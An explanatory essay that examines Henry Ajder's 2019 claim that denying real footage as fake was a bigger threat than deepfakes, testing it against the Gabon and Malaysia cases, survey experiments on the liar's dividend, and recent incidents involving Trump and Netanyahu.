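# Henry Ajder on deepfakes, the liar's dividend and political disinformation

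## Who Henry Ajder is and what he argued in 2019

Henry Ajder is a British researcher and adviser on deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Ajder is the first-named author of *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the deepfake videos then online. He thought the risk that people would dismiss real footage as fake was more tangible than the risk that voters would believe forged footage, which was the focus of most political worry at the time. He has since warned repeatedly against overstating what deepfakes do to elections.

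The word "deepfake" comes from pornography. On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called u/deepfakes opened a forum for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but the software was published on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other programmers improved it. The word's meaning then widened. Ajder told TechInformed (2024), a technology news site, that there is still no universally agreed definition, and that some people describe ChatGPT as "deepfake for text". The broader term is synthetic media, which covers any video, audio, image or text that AI has generated or altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive.

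Ajder studied philosophy at Warwick and Cambridge before working on deepfakes. In 2019 he worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company later renamed Sensity, where he was head of research, according to TechInformed. Accounts of what he did next differ. TechInformed says he led a synthetic media research programme at MIT, while the speakers' agency Champions Speakers lists him as a lead researcher there in 2021. The safest description is probably the narrower one in *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released* by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. It credits him with the lead research for one report, a joint project with the Co-Creation Studio at MIT's Open Documentary Lab.

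He also presented *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, a BBC Radio 4 series that Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder* dates to 2022 and the speakers' agency to 2021. He founded Latent Space Advisory, which gives companies and governments strategic guidance on AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Henry Ajder*. He has advised organisations including Meta, Adobe, the accountancy firm EY and the UK government, and SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* adds Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. He is a senior research associate at the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge. His case about deepfakes has reached the public mostly through industry reports, journalism and interviews, so other people have had to test it.

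### The 2019 survey

Deeptrace sold tools for detecting and monitoring synthetic media, so it had a commercial interest in the threat. Its founder, Giorgio Patrini, was open about the connection. In the survey's foreword, which he also posted on his own site as *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019), he wrote that the company's research supplied "crucial intelligence for enhancing our detection technology". He also warned that democracies around the world were at risk without "defensive countermeasures", which Deeptrace sold. This is a reason to read the survey's stronger adjectives with care. The counts are easier to judge because an appendix explains how the team arrived at them.

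The team counted deepfake videos in June and July 2019. They typed "deepfake" into the search boxes of the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites and recorded the number of results, 802 in all. They found sites dedicated to deepfake pornography through Google and forum links, and these held 13,254 videos. Searching YouTube for the word mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only videos from channels that published deepfakes exclusively or for the most part. They added results from keyword searches on Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion, and checked the videos from these general platforms by hand.

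The total was 14,678 videos, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018, which Ajder and colleagues rounded up to "almost 100%". Pornography made up 96% of the total, leaving about 620 videos of every other kind. Every subject in the pornographic videos the team analysed was a woman. Four of the dedicated pornography sites had drawn more than 134 million views between them. Politicians made up 12% of the people shown in the YouTube deepfakes.

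These figures are good evidence of what people mostly used the technology for in 2019, but much weaker evidence about political deception, because the method finds deepfakes that somebody has openly labelled. A person who forges a minister's speech to fool voters has no reason to tag it "deepfake" or upload it to a hobbyists' channel. The team did not count videos on Facebook, Twitter or private messaging services, and all their sources came from the English-speaking internet. Two of the dedicated sites also carried videos that may have involved no AI, and the team counted them, which could have inflated the figures.

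The political chapter relies on cases rather than counts. The two main cases are videos from Gabon and Malaysia that a politician's opponents or supporters called deepfakes, but in which analysts found no sign of manipulation. Deeptrace had given technical advice on both. They are the basis for one of the survey's five conclusions, that "Awareness of deepfakes alone is destabilizing political processes", because it undermines the perceived objectivity of videos of public figures. On this view, awareness of deepfakes can do political damage even when no one has made one.

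### The liar's dividend

By then the idea was a year and a half old. Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, set it out in February 2018 in *Deepfakes*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They expected the spread of deepfakes to make the public "more willing to disbelieve true but uncomfortable facts". They named the idea that summer in the draft of a long law article, *Deep Fakes* (2018), which they dated 14 July and posted a week later. The draft said that deepfakes make it easier for liars to avoid accountability for things that are true, and tentatively called this "what might be understood as a 'liar's dividend'". In the version that the California Law Review published, the wording became "what we call the 'liar's dividend'", and the phrase also appeared in a section heading.

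They called it a dividend because, they argued, it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A public that has learned to distrust video will distrust genuine video too, and a guilty person can exploit that distrust. This conclusion is awkward for anyone whose job is to warn people about deepfakes, including Ajder.

The 2019 survey describes the liar's dividend without using the phrase, although its authors thank Citron for her help and quote her on pornography. The term is easier to find in Ajder's later, joint work. WITNESS and MIT Open Documentary Lab's *¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021), the Spanish summary of a report he co-wrote that year, includes a question about how democratic societies can keep "deepfake panic" and the "dividendo del mentiroso" from being used against them.

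### How the argument runs

Ajder and his colleagues stated their conclusion in one sentence and left most of the reasoning implicit. Chesney and Citron's work makes it possible to fill in the steps.

The starting point is that people know video can be faked. They can learn this from news coverage or warnings without ever seeing a deepfake. One of the best-known early examples, a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele released in 2018, was a public service announcement about the dangers of the technology.

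This knowledge then makes an accusation of fakery believable even when the footage is genuine. Patrini's foreword explains that people used to treat a recording of a familiar face or voice as authentic "by definition", because no commonly available technology could have produced a convincing substitute. Someone caught on camera had to explain the recording away, but now they can claim that any recording is fake. Chesney and Citron add that people already tend to accept information that pleases them and ignore what contradicts their beliefs, so a politician's supporters may need very little persuading. The argument depends mostly on this step, which is a claim about how audiences behave. In 2019 the claim was plausible and supported by a few cases, but the experiments came later.

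The next premise is that authenticity is slow and hard to prove. Forensic analysis, the technical examination of a recording for signs of manipulation, can show that a video is fake, but when it finds nothing, the video may be genuine or a skilled forgery. In 2018, Chesney and Citron cited Hany Farid, a leading specialist in the field, as saying that technology that could conclusively tell real from fake was decades away. The disinformation researcher Aviv Ovadya added in MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) that proving a real thing is real is different from getting the public to believe it.

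Making a good deepfake took some skill in 2019, but casting doubt on a recording, as MIT Technology Review put it, "requires no tech at all". Sam Gregory of WITNESS told the magazine that citizens and activists in Brazil feared a film of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

The premise about proof varies most with circumstances. Chesney and Citron open their article with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which seemed to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers exposed it quickly, partly because the genuine image was already circulating widely and available at its source. The same conditions should make a false denial hard to sustain. The liar's dividend should therefore be much greater for a single clip from an anonymous phone than for a speech that a dozen cameras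 recorded.

In the same MIT Technology Review article, on 10 October 2019, Ajder also argued that the dismissal of real footage was a bigger problem than the forgery of false footage, which these steps don't show. He granted that fake media passed off as real was a risk to politics, but said the more tangible threat "right now" was that "the idea of deepfakes can be invoked to make the real appear fake". He also complained that sensational speculation had overshadowed the cases in which deepfakes had already had an effect.

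The evidence for this comparison was thin. It weighed two cases, the Gabon and Malaysia videos, against the magazine's report that Deeptrace had found no known instance of a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. That is suggestive, but the survey was badly placed to find covert political fakes, so the lack of known instances deserves less confidence than the two cases. Ajder's wording was suitably modest, and "right now" limits the claim to the autumn of 2019. Better and cheaper forgeries could make the comparison false without changing the mechanism. In the survey, Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before someone tried to manipulate an election with deepfakes.

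### Denial, doubt and other deceptions

Some people reject a genuine recording through strategic denial, calling it fake to escape blame even though they know it is real. Others sincerely doubt that it is real. Chesney and Citron discuss both behaviours, as does Ajder. Chesney and Citron's Lawfare essay is mainly about a public that finds a "ready excuse" to disregard unwelcome evidence, while their law article puts the liar first. Ajder's description of an idea that someone can "invoke" suggests strategy, but the survey's remark about the perceived objectivity of video fits sincere doubt just as well.

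Better evidence may persuade a sincere doubter, but a strategic denier already knows the truth and will respond only to the prospect of being caught. Strictly speaking, only the denier benefits from the liar's dividend, though that benefit depends on sincere doubt among the audience. Outsiders often cannot tell a doubter from a denier, because the difference lies in what the speaker knows.

Shallowfakes, also called cheapfakes, are recordings that somebody has made misleading without AI, by simple means such as a cut, a change of speed or a false caption. In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread online after somebody had slowed it so that she seemed to slur her words. It drew more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page, and commenters called her drunk. Six months earlier the White House had shared a sped-up clip to justify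 taking the CNN reporter Jim Acosta's press pass. In the clip, he seemed to strike an intern's arm away. He got the pass back about two weeks later.

Both cases are in the 2019 survey, and they limit what Ajder's comparison can mean. At the time, false footage made without AI was passing as real in American politics, with large audiences and consequences. His claim holds up best as a comparison between two effects of deepfakes. It is much less useful for judging whether false video in general was a smaller problem than the dismissal of true video. Deeptrace's kind of product would not have helped either. Britt Paris, who studies manipulated media, told MIT Technology Review that technical methods for catching deepfakes could not have caught these clips. Exposing them required journalists whom the public trusted.

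*Just Joking!*, the 2021 report that Ajder wrote with the film and media scholar Joshua Glick for WITNESS and MIT, examined more than 70 deepfakes connected with satire, art or activism. Some mocked authoritarian leaders. In others, people used comedy to attack marginalised groups and, once a video had spread and done harm, said that it was only a joke. Unlike someone who uses the liar's dividend to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, people who make this excuse admit that the recording is fake and dispute its purpose.

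Intent is hard to establish here too, and even clips made without intent to deceive can mislead people. *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021), an excerpt from the report, describes a series of fake Tom Cruise clips on the TikTok account DeepTomCruise. Their makers did not mean to deceive anyone, but the clips fooled some viewers once they circulated elsewhere. A prominent label might have prevented this, but artists disagree about whether labels weaken their work. Stephanie Lepp, who made synthetic confessions by public figures such as the US judge Brett Kavanaugh, added watermarks and disclaimers because she thinks a video can move people who know it is fake. Bill Posters, co-creator of a series that included a fake Mark Zuckerberg, prefers to leave out introductory text because he believes it would weaken the work. Ajder and Glick saw no single solution that would suit every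 case.

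## The Gabon and Malaysia videos

The Gabonese video was a New Year address by the country's president, and the Malaysian one was a sex video that surfaced about five months later. The two cases have little in common except that people claimed the videos were fake, and neither is as clear an example of the liar's dividend as later accounts suggest.

### A president out of sight

In 2009 Ali Bongo became president of the central African country of Gabon after the death of his father, Omar, who had ruled since 1967. On 24 October 2018 he had a stroke while attending a conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. He did not return to Gabon that year.

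Sources differ on the date of the stroke. Ajder and colleagues put it in August 2018, and *Gabon*, an article by the digital rights group Internet Without Borders, gives 24 August. October is almost certainly right. Africanews (2019) gave 24 October in a report published the day after the New Year address, and the government made its first statement about Bongo's health on 28 October. The August version has the same day of the month and the same city, so it looks like a slip. The difference matters a little because an August stroke would double Bongo's absence before the address from about two months to four.

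The government's statements did much to make people suspicious. On 28 October, after four days of silence, a spokesman announced that Bongo had "severe fatigue" and dismissed other accounts as fake news, according to Radiolab's *Breaking Bongo* (2019), an American radio documentary. The next day, Reuters reported that he had had a stroke. The presidency later admitted that he was seriously ill and had had surgery. The vice-president did not announce that it had been a stroke until 9 December, as Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* recounted in March 2019. In the meantime, the public had seen one photograph and two videos without sound.

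Brett Carter, who studies central African politics, told Radiolab that some people believe the authorities hid the death of an earlier president, Omar Bongo, for three weeks in 2009. Under the constitution, if the president was unfit to lead, the head of the Senate would take over and an election would follow within 60 days. Julie Owono of Internet Without Borders told Mother Jones that civil society groups saw this as a reason for the government to lie. So by the end of December many Gabonese people had good reasons, unrelated to AI, to distrust any official video of Ali Bongo.

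### The address and the forensic evidence

Bongo recorded the very short address in Rabat, Morocco, where he was convalescing, and the government released it on 31 December. In the text printed by the Gabonese newspaper L'Union (2019), he admitted to "a difficult period" and told viewers that, as they could see, he was better. When the newspaper asked his spokesman, Ike Ngouoni, about the view that the speech was a public relations exercise, he replied that Bongo had only wanted to offer his good wishes, not to silence any controversy. In the same interview, Ngouoni offered the address as proof that the president was overcoming his health problems.

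Many viewers drew the opposite conclusion. Bongo slurred some words and his face looked stiff. His right arm was "strangely immobile", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty*. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the two previous elections, argued that the video was a deepfake. He told Mother Jones that the face seemed "almost suspended above his jaw" and that the eyes moved out of time with the jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Infrequent blinking was a known flaw of early deepfakes, because the software learned from photographs, in which people's eyes are usually open.

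Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, compared the address with several earlier videos of Bongo and found that neither the speech patterns nor the appearance matched. "Something doesn't look right," he told the magazine, but he would not give a definitive verdict. Deeptrace, the company where Ajder worked, told the magazine that it did not believe the video was a deepfake but could not be sure.

A stroke would also explain all of these observations, including the blink count. It can slur a person's speech and weaken one side of the face and body, so a comparison with footage from before October 2018 cannot show whether the video was fake or Bongo was ill. The arm is, if anything, evidence against a deepfake, because the face-swapping software of the time altered only faces. It is also hard to see why a government that wanted to fake a healthy president would make him mumble. Marc Ona Essangui,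 an environmental activist, believed that the government was using the video to hide how ill Bongo was, so the deepfake theory would have supported his view. He still thought that the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences.

In September 2019 Ajder and colleagues reported that "subsequent forensic analysis" had found no signs of manipulation in the Bongo video, but they did not name the analysts or describe the method. Two months later, the forensic specialists whom Radiolab consulted still could not tell whether it was a deepfake. Internet Without Borders explained that heavy compression of a video can hide the traces that would expose a deepfake. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to some mixture of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. It cites Sarah Cahlan's Washington Post investigation of February 2020,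 whose headline partly blamed "misinformation" for the coup attempt, a much broader category than deepfakes.

Bongo has since made public appearances, which disproves the theory that he was dead. The address was probably genuine footage of a man recovering from a stroke, although no test has proved it.

### What the soldiers said

Before dawn on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the national radio station in Libreville, the capital. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of the Republican Guard, read a statement announcing a "national restoration council". He told soldiers to find weapons and told civilians to occupy airports and public buildings. The attempt collapsed within hours. Security forces found Obiang under a bed in a house near the station, according to that day's running account in Financial Afrik (2019). The army killed two of his supporters, and the authorities arrested him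 and seven others, as The Global Observatory reported.

Financial Afrik also printed the full statement, which is the best evidence of what the video meant to the plotters. In it, Obiang complained that an address meant to close the debate about Bongo's health had instead strengthened doubts about his capacity to govern. He accused the people around Bongo of using him and displaying "a sick man deprived of several of his physical and mental faculties". He never mentioned a deepfake or suggested that the footage was false.

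When he spoke of "manipulation", he meant that a man who really was ill had been put on display. His complaint makes sense only if the man on screen was Bongo, because viewers could not have learned how ill the president was from a forged video. The soldiers and Moubamba therefore held incompatible views of the same two minutes of film, although both thought the government was hiding something.

Ajder and colleagues worded this point accurately, writing only that the soldiers had cited the strangeness of the footage as a sign that all was not well with Bongo. But the sentence comes right after Moubamba's claim, under a heading about deepfakes "accelerating political unrest", so a reader could easily conclude that the soldiers shared his view. MIT Technology Review explicitly claimed that "the mere idea of deepfakes" had been enough to speed up the unravelling of a precarious situation.

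Judging by the statement, the coup attempt did not depend on the deepfake rumour. Obiang had other grievances that were older than the video. He accused senior officers of complicity and of putting their own interests before the nation's. He also promised to stop the people who, he said, had young Gabonese killed on the night of 31 August 2016. That night, after a presidential election, the Republican Guard, Obiang's own unit, attacked the headquarters of the losing candidate, Jean Ping. The official results had given Bongo 95% of the vote in one province, on a turnout of more than 99%, which was enough for a narrow national victory. Carter told Radiolab that the assault killed at least two or three dozen people.

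A president's incapacity is a familiar trigger for coups, with or without a doubtful video. The Conversation pointed to Togo in 2005, Guinea in 2008 and Guinea-Bissau in 2012, where the death of a leader prompted military intervention, and noted that Obiang cited the leadership vacuum. The army did remove Bongo in August 2023, hours after officials declared him the winner of another disputed election. GZERO Media's *Another day, another coup in Africa* attributes that coup, which involved no doubtful video, to the election and to anger at the dynasty's wealth.

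The rumour could still have had an indirect effect, by stirring up the civilians whom the soldiers hoped to bring into the streets. Radiolab's reporting provides some evidence for this. It covered Gabonese activists in the United States and France who were saying that the president was dead, and whose videos had a large audience in Gabon. Obiang's statement included the line "we are going to do what we have never done", which was close to the activists' slogan. One of them, Alain-Serge Obame, wept when he heard it. The plotters had apparently been listening to the activists.

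But that campaign had begun weeks before the address and did not depend on deepfakes. The activists had already dismissed the earlier silent videos as fakes, and one man told Radiolab that he believed a body double in a mask was playing the president. Carter recalled that the first word people used about the New Year address was "puppet". The deepfake theory eventually became dominant, but it is unclear how far it had spread in the week between the address and the coup attempt. The Gabonese news site Gabonreview raised the possibility of a deepfake in January 2019, and the Mother Jones article that carried Moubamba's claim abroad appeared in March. If the theory spread mainly after 7 January, it cannot have done much to cause the coup attempt that day.

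Some activists also had political reasons to encourage the belief that Bongo was dead, which complicates the account of a public that sincerely mistook a real video for a fake. Elvine Adjembe, a researcher in New York, described a split between activists who wanted to establish the facts about Bongo's health and those who wanted to provoke an uprising by declaring him dead. The second group won, and one of its members, Franck Jocktane, told Radiolab that he never personally said Bongo was dead but left his wording vague "on purpose". Some activists posted images of a corpse in a hospital bed with the face blurred. Many of the Gabonese people Radiolab's local reporter interviewed did believe Bongo was dead, so the audience's doubt seems to have been sincere even where the people encouraging it were being tactical.

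### The Malaysian video

Farid told Mother Jones in March 2019 that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had sent him videos to analyse, many of which purported to show them in compromising sexual situations. Three months later, a similar video threatened the career of one of Malaysia's most powerful ministers.

Azmin Ali was minister of economic affairs and deputy president of the People's Justice Party (PKR). The party's president, Anwar Ibrahim, was the agreed successor to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and many saw Azmin as a possible rival for the post. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, punishable by prison and whipping. Anwar had spent about a decade in jail under the sodomy law on charges he called political, according to The Fiji Times' *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot*.

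According to Malaysiakini, journalists received leaked clips through WhatsApp groups on 11 June 2019. The clips showed two men having sex. The next day Haziq Abdullah Abdul Aziz, a former party youth leader and an aide in another ministry, released a video in which he said that he was one of the men and that the other was Azmin. Police later arrested Haziq. Azmin denied any involvement and called the affair a "nefarious plot" to destroy his career. According to Ajder and colleagues, Azmin and his supporters, including Mahathir, argued that the sex video was a realistic deepfake, but international experts could find no signs of manipulation.

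The case was still unresolved when the survey went to press. By then the police chief, Hamid Bador, had made a statement that seemed to help Azmin. He said that facial recognition was "negative" and could not link the man in the video to the person in question. He added that the leader of a political party had paid "hundreds of thousands of ringgit" to have the video produced and distributed, as Amy Chew reported in the South China Morning Post. The payment does not necessarily mean that the video was forged, because a plotter can also pay for a genuine recording.

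The attorney general, Tommy Thomas, closed the case on 9 January 2020. According to his statement, which The Edge Markets quoted at length, the national agency CyberSecurity Malaysia had concluded that the videos were "authentic" but could not determine who was in them, because the resolution was too poor for facial recognition. Forensic experts in the United States confirmed the agency's findings in December 2019, citing the low quality and the small number of frames in which the men were clearly visible. A further report, which a private individual sent to the police, also found that nobody could be identified. The prosecutors unanimously advised against any charges, and Thomas agreed, but he left open the possibility of reopening the investigation if new evidence appeared.

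A prominent lawyer, Haniff Khatri Abdulla, then asked whether the authorities would act against the man who had confessed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Will any action be taken against Haziq over sex video* (2020). The question was reasonable because the man's confession did not depend on the video's resolution. But the confession does not prove who the other man was, and his identity remains unknown.

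The finding that the clips were authentic counts against the claim that they were deepfakes, but it does not show that Azmin lied when he denied being in them, because an unaltered recording could show a different man. The finding also deserves a little caution, since poor resolution can hide signs of manipulation as well as a man's features.

### Comparing the two cases

The Gabon case lacks the beneficiary that the liar's dividend requires, someone who tries to escape blame by calling real footage fake. The government released the video and wanted people to believe it. The people who called it fake were the government's opponents, and they were not trying to escape blame for anything it showed. The nearest thing to a self-serving denial came in October, when the spokesman dismissed rumours about Bongo's health as fake news, but that denial didn't depend on deepfakes. The case does support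 the broader worry that genuine footage may fail to convince a public that knows about forgery, though the government's record of concealment explains much of the distrust.

The Malaysian case resembles the liar's dividend because a politician faced a damaging recording, and he and his allies said it was fake. It is a true instance only if Azmin was the man in the recording and knew the footage was genuine, and nobody has established either. It is also doubtful that the deepfake claim spared him a prosecution. Thomas cited expert advice that the videos were authentic, and he dropped the case because the picture was too blurred to identify anyone. The claim may have helped Azmin with his party or with voters, but the survey offers no evidence on that, and Malaysian politicians were blaming sex scandals on political plots long before deepfakes existed.

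Ajder and colleagues overstated the evidence when they introduced these as two cases in which "deepfakes have played a significant role in creating or exacerbating political crises", since no one has shown that either video was a deepfake. The survey's next sentence refers more carefully to "growing awareness of deepfakes", which is presumably what they meant. Awareness did play some part in both places, since people used the idea to explain or reject what they saw. That doesn't show that its part was significant, and the plotters' own words suggest that it wasn't in the Gabonese coup attempt.

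Later writers have dropped the distinction. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), the Gabonese military "believed the video was a fake", which is the reverse of what Obiang read out on the radio. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a technical review, repeats the error and adds a new one about Malaysia, describing an attempt to bring down the minister with "deepfake-based fabricated media". Malaysia's attorney general had announced five years earlier that the clips were authentic.

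## Does calling real footage fake work?

Ajder's argument depends most on audiences believing false claims that real material is fake. Researchers have tested this since 2019, and their results conflict on video, the medium that worried him most.

### Denials in the American experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno published the first test, *The Liar's Dividend*, in the American Political Science Review in 2024. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real scandals in which four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In two experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds while others read a transcript of it. The other three used text alone.

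Most participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician, while a control group saw none. One kind of denial appealed to general uncertainty. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a summary for the Brookings Institution, quotes its central line: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." Another blamed the politician's opponents and tried to rally supporters. Participants who had watched a clip read that it was a deepfake, and those who had read a transcript read that the story was false and misleading. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

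Both kinds of denial increased support for politicians when the scandal was reported in text. Across four experiments, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium-sized effect. In February 2021, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile, so partisan loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

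With video, by contrast, neither denial produced a detectable gain in February 2021. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and the second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. The two samples also came from different survey platforms.

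Some of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. Saying that a written story is false is a smaller claim than saying that somebody made a fake video, and the experiments can't separate this difference from the effect of the medium.

It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. Three of the experiments that compared a denial with silence found no effect on belief in the scandal. In a fourth, which used a clearer question about whether the politician "really said" the words, the denial lowered belief from 44% to about 35%.

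The liar's dividend is supposed to be a gain beyond what ordinary denial brings. The most direct test of it was an experiment with 2,996 people in October 2021, which used only text. It compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These experiments show that denial helps, at least against text, but not that talk of misinformation makes it more effective. Schiff and colleagues point out that even a plain denial may work better now than it once did, which their design could not test.

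### Slurred speech in a German experiment

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that video resists denial. In early 2024 they showed German participants a genuine clip of slurred speech by either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement calling the clip a deepfake, similar to the American appeal to uncertainty.

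The final sample was 182 people with an average age of about 30, and 63% were students. The study used clips of foreign politicians, so few participants would know the clips or have a partisan stake in them.

Participants rated both men much higher as leaders after the deepfake claim than after the apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more inclined to think that the clip was manipulated. On that measure, where 4 meant undecided, Phelan's clip scored 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology, and Comey's scored 4.12 and 3.32. The average viewer was therefore undecided after Comey's deepfake claim, and also after Phelan's apology, even though Phelan had apparently accepted that the footage was real.

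Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that this change in belief accounted for 0.20 points, about a sixth, of the average 1.22-point gap in leadership scores. The exact share is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and relied on a single question about manipulation. But most of the benefit remains unexplained, and the apology is an obvious possible reason for it.

A politician who apologizes acknowledges the footage, and viewers could reasonably take the apology as an admission of drunkenness. The German experiment did not include a group that saw no response, so it can't show whether the denial raised the politicians' scores or the apology lowered them. The American video experiments compared denial with silence, which is a better test of whether a politician gains anything by lying.

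This may not be the whole answer, because apologizing doesn't seem to have hurt politicians much in the American text experiments. There the appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by less than it beat silence, although the two margins come from different samples. Perhaps politicians get some credit for showing remorse over an offensive remark, whereas apologizing for being drunk at work admits the incompetence that the German questions measured.

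The American data are also older, from 2021 and 2022, before realistic image and voice generators were in wide use. Germans in 2024 had more reason to think a video might be fake. If that explains the difference, denials of video are becoming more effective. But the Germans read the kind of denial that had failed against video in both American experiments, so the change would have had to happen in little more than a year.

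Grohmann and colleagues offer another explanation. Half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. The content of the footage may also have mattered. An offensive sentence is hard to explain away once viewers have heard it, but slurred speech has innocent causes and is easy to fake, as the slowed-down Pelosi video had shown.

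An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same unfamiliar clip followed by silence, an apology, a plain denial or a deepfake claim. Neither team did this. The German result is good evidence that a politician caught on video may do better by falsely calling the footage a deepfake than by apologizing, but much weaker evidence that the lie works better than saying nothing.

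### Warnings and genuine video

People can also come to doubt a genuine video without any politician denying it. In two online experiments in 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested whether a warning about deepfakes is enough to cause that doubt (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). Some participants saw a notice above their video saying that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people "appear to say things they've never said". The notice did not say that the video itself was fake.

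In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. The warning increased belief that the video was a deepfake by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale for the real recording and by 0.5 points for the deepfake. It made people more suspicious of both videos but didn't help them tell the two apart.

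The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analysed 1,925 people who already knew his party, because the clip would surprise them. The warning raised belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.26 points, and the share who thought so rose from 24% to 35%. With the warning, the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion also fell by 14 percentage points.

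This is the best experimental support for Ajder's claim that awareness of deepfakes alone can damage trust in real footage. It also supports Chesney and Citron's worry about educating the public. Still, a capitalised "WARNING" directly above a video is a strong hint about that video, whatever its wording. People usually read about deepfakes in the news, days or months before they see a particular clip, and Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect fades. They caution that their result applies to alarmist messages, and that other ways of teaching people about deepfakes may do less harm.

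### The White House window

On 1 September 2025 a video circulated of someone throwing a black bag and a long white object from an upper window of the White House. The press team told several news outlets it showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone", as Newsday (2025) reported. Hours later Donald Trump told reporters the video had "got to be fake". He said the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each, then added: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

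Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the Bongo video, found that the shadows were physically consistent and that the flags moved without the usual signs of AI generation. Together with the staff's statement, his findings make it very likely that the footage was genuine.

Trump's denial may not have been strategic, since nobody has established whether he knew what his staff had said. His reason had some basis, because Michelle Obama had said in 2015 that the windows in the house didn't open. He also had very little to escape, because the official explanation was routine maintenance, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he gained by contradicting it.

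His remark about blaming AI is more revealing than the denial because it describes the liar's dividend almost exactly. He had also made a similar claim before. According to The Star's *Fake news?*, a reprinted Associated Press analysis, in 2023 he accused the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes him, of using AI in an advertisement that showed him stumbling over his words. The group said it had not used AI. That case fits the theory better because the footage embarrassed him, but again the report contains no evidence that his claim changed anyone's mind.

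Other politicians have made similar claims. On the day Trump spoke about the window, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that a video of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean was "very likely" AI-generated. He was disputing another government's account, so calling footage fake can be politically useful even to someone with no scandal to hide.

### Netanyahu's fingers

In March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had the opposite problem, because many people would not believe genuine footage of him. Rumours that he was dead had already begun to spread during the war with Iran. Tuquero (2026) recounts in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* that posts on 9 March claimed an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother, and that two days later people seized on the prime minister's absence from a meeting. A fake video of a man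 resembling him lying on rubble was also circulating. As with Ali Bongo, the leader's absence had made people suspicious before they saw the video they called fake.

On 12 March Netanyahu gave a filmed press briefing. Viewers shared a frame in which his hand seemed to have six fingers, a familiar flaw in AI-generated images. *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (Arab News, 2026) reports that one such post on X drew nearly five million views, and attributes the extra finger to a trick of the light. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. Sceptics replied that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The café published its own pictures of the visit, its interior matched earlier images, and researchers found that the screen's date was in 2026. On 17 March he appeared in another video with the American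 ambassador and counted his fingers again.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms between 9 and 17 March. The count measures attention rather than belief, since people also used the phrase to mock or correct the rumour. But the detailed objections to each new video suggest that at least some of the doubt was sincere.

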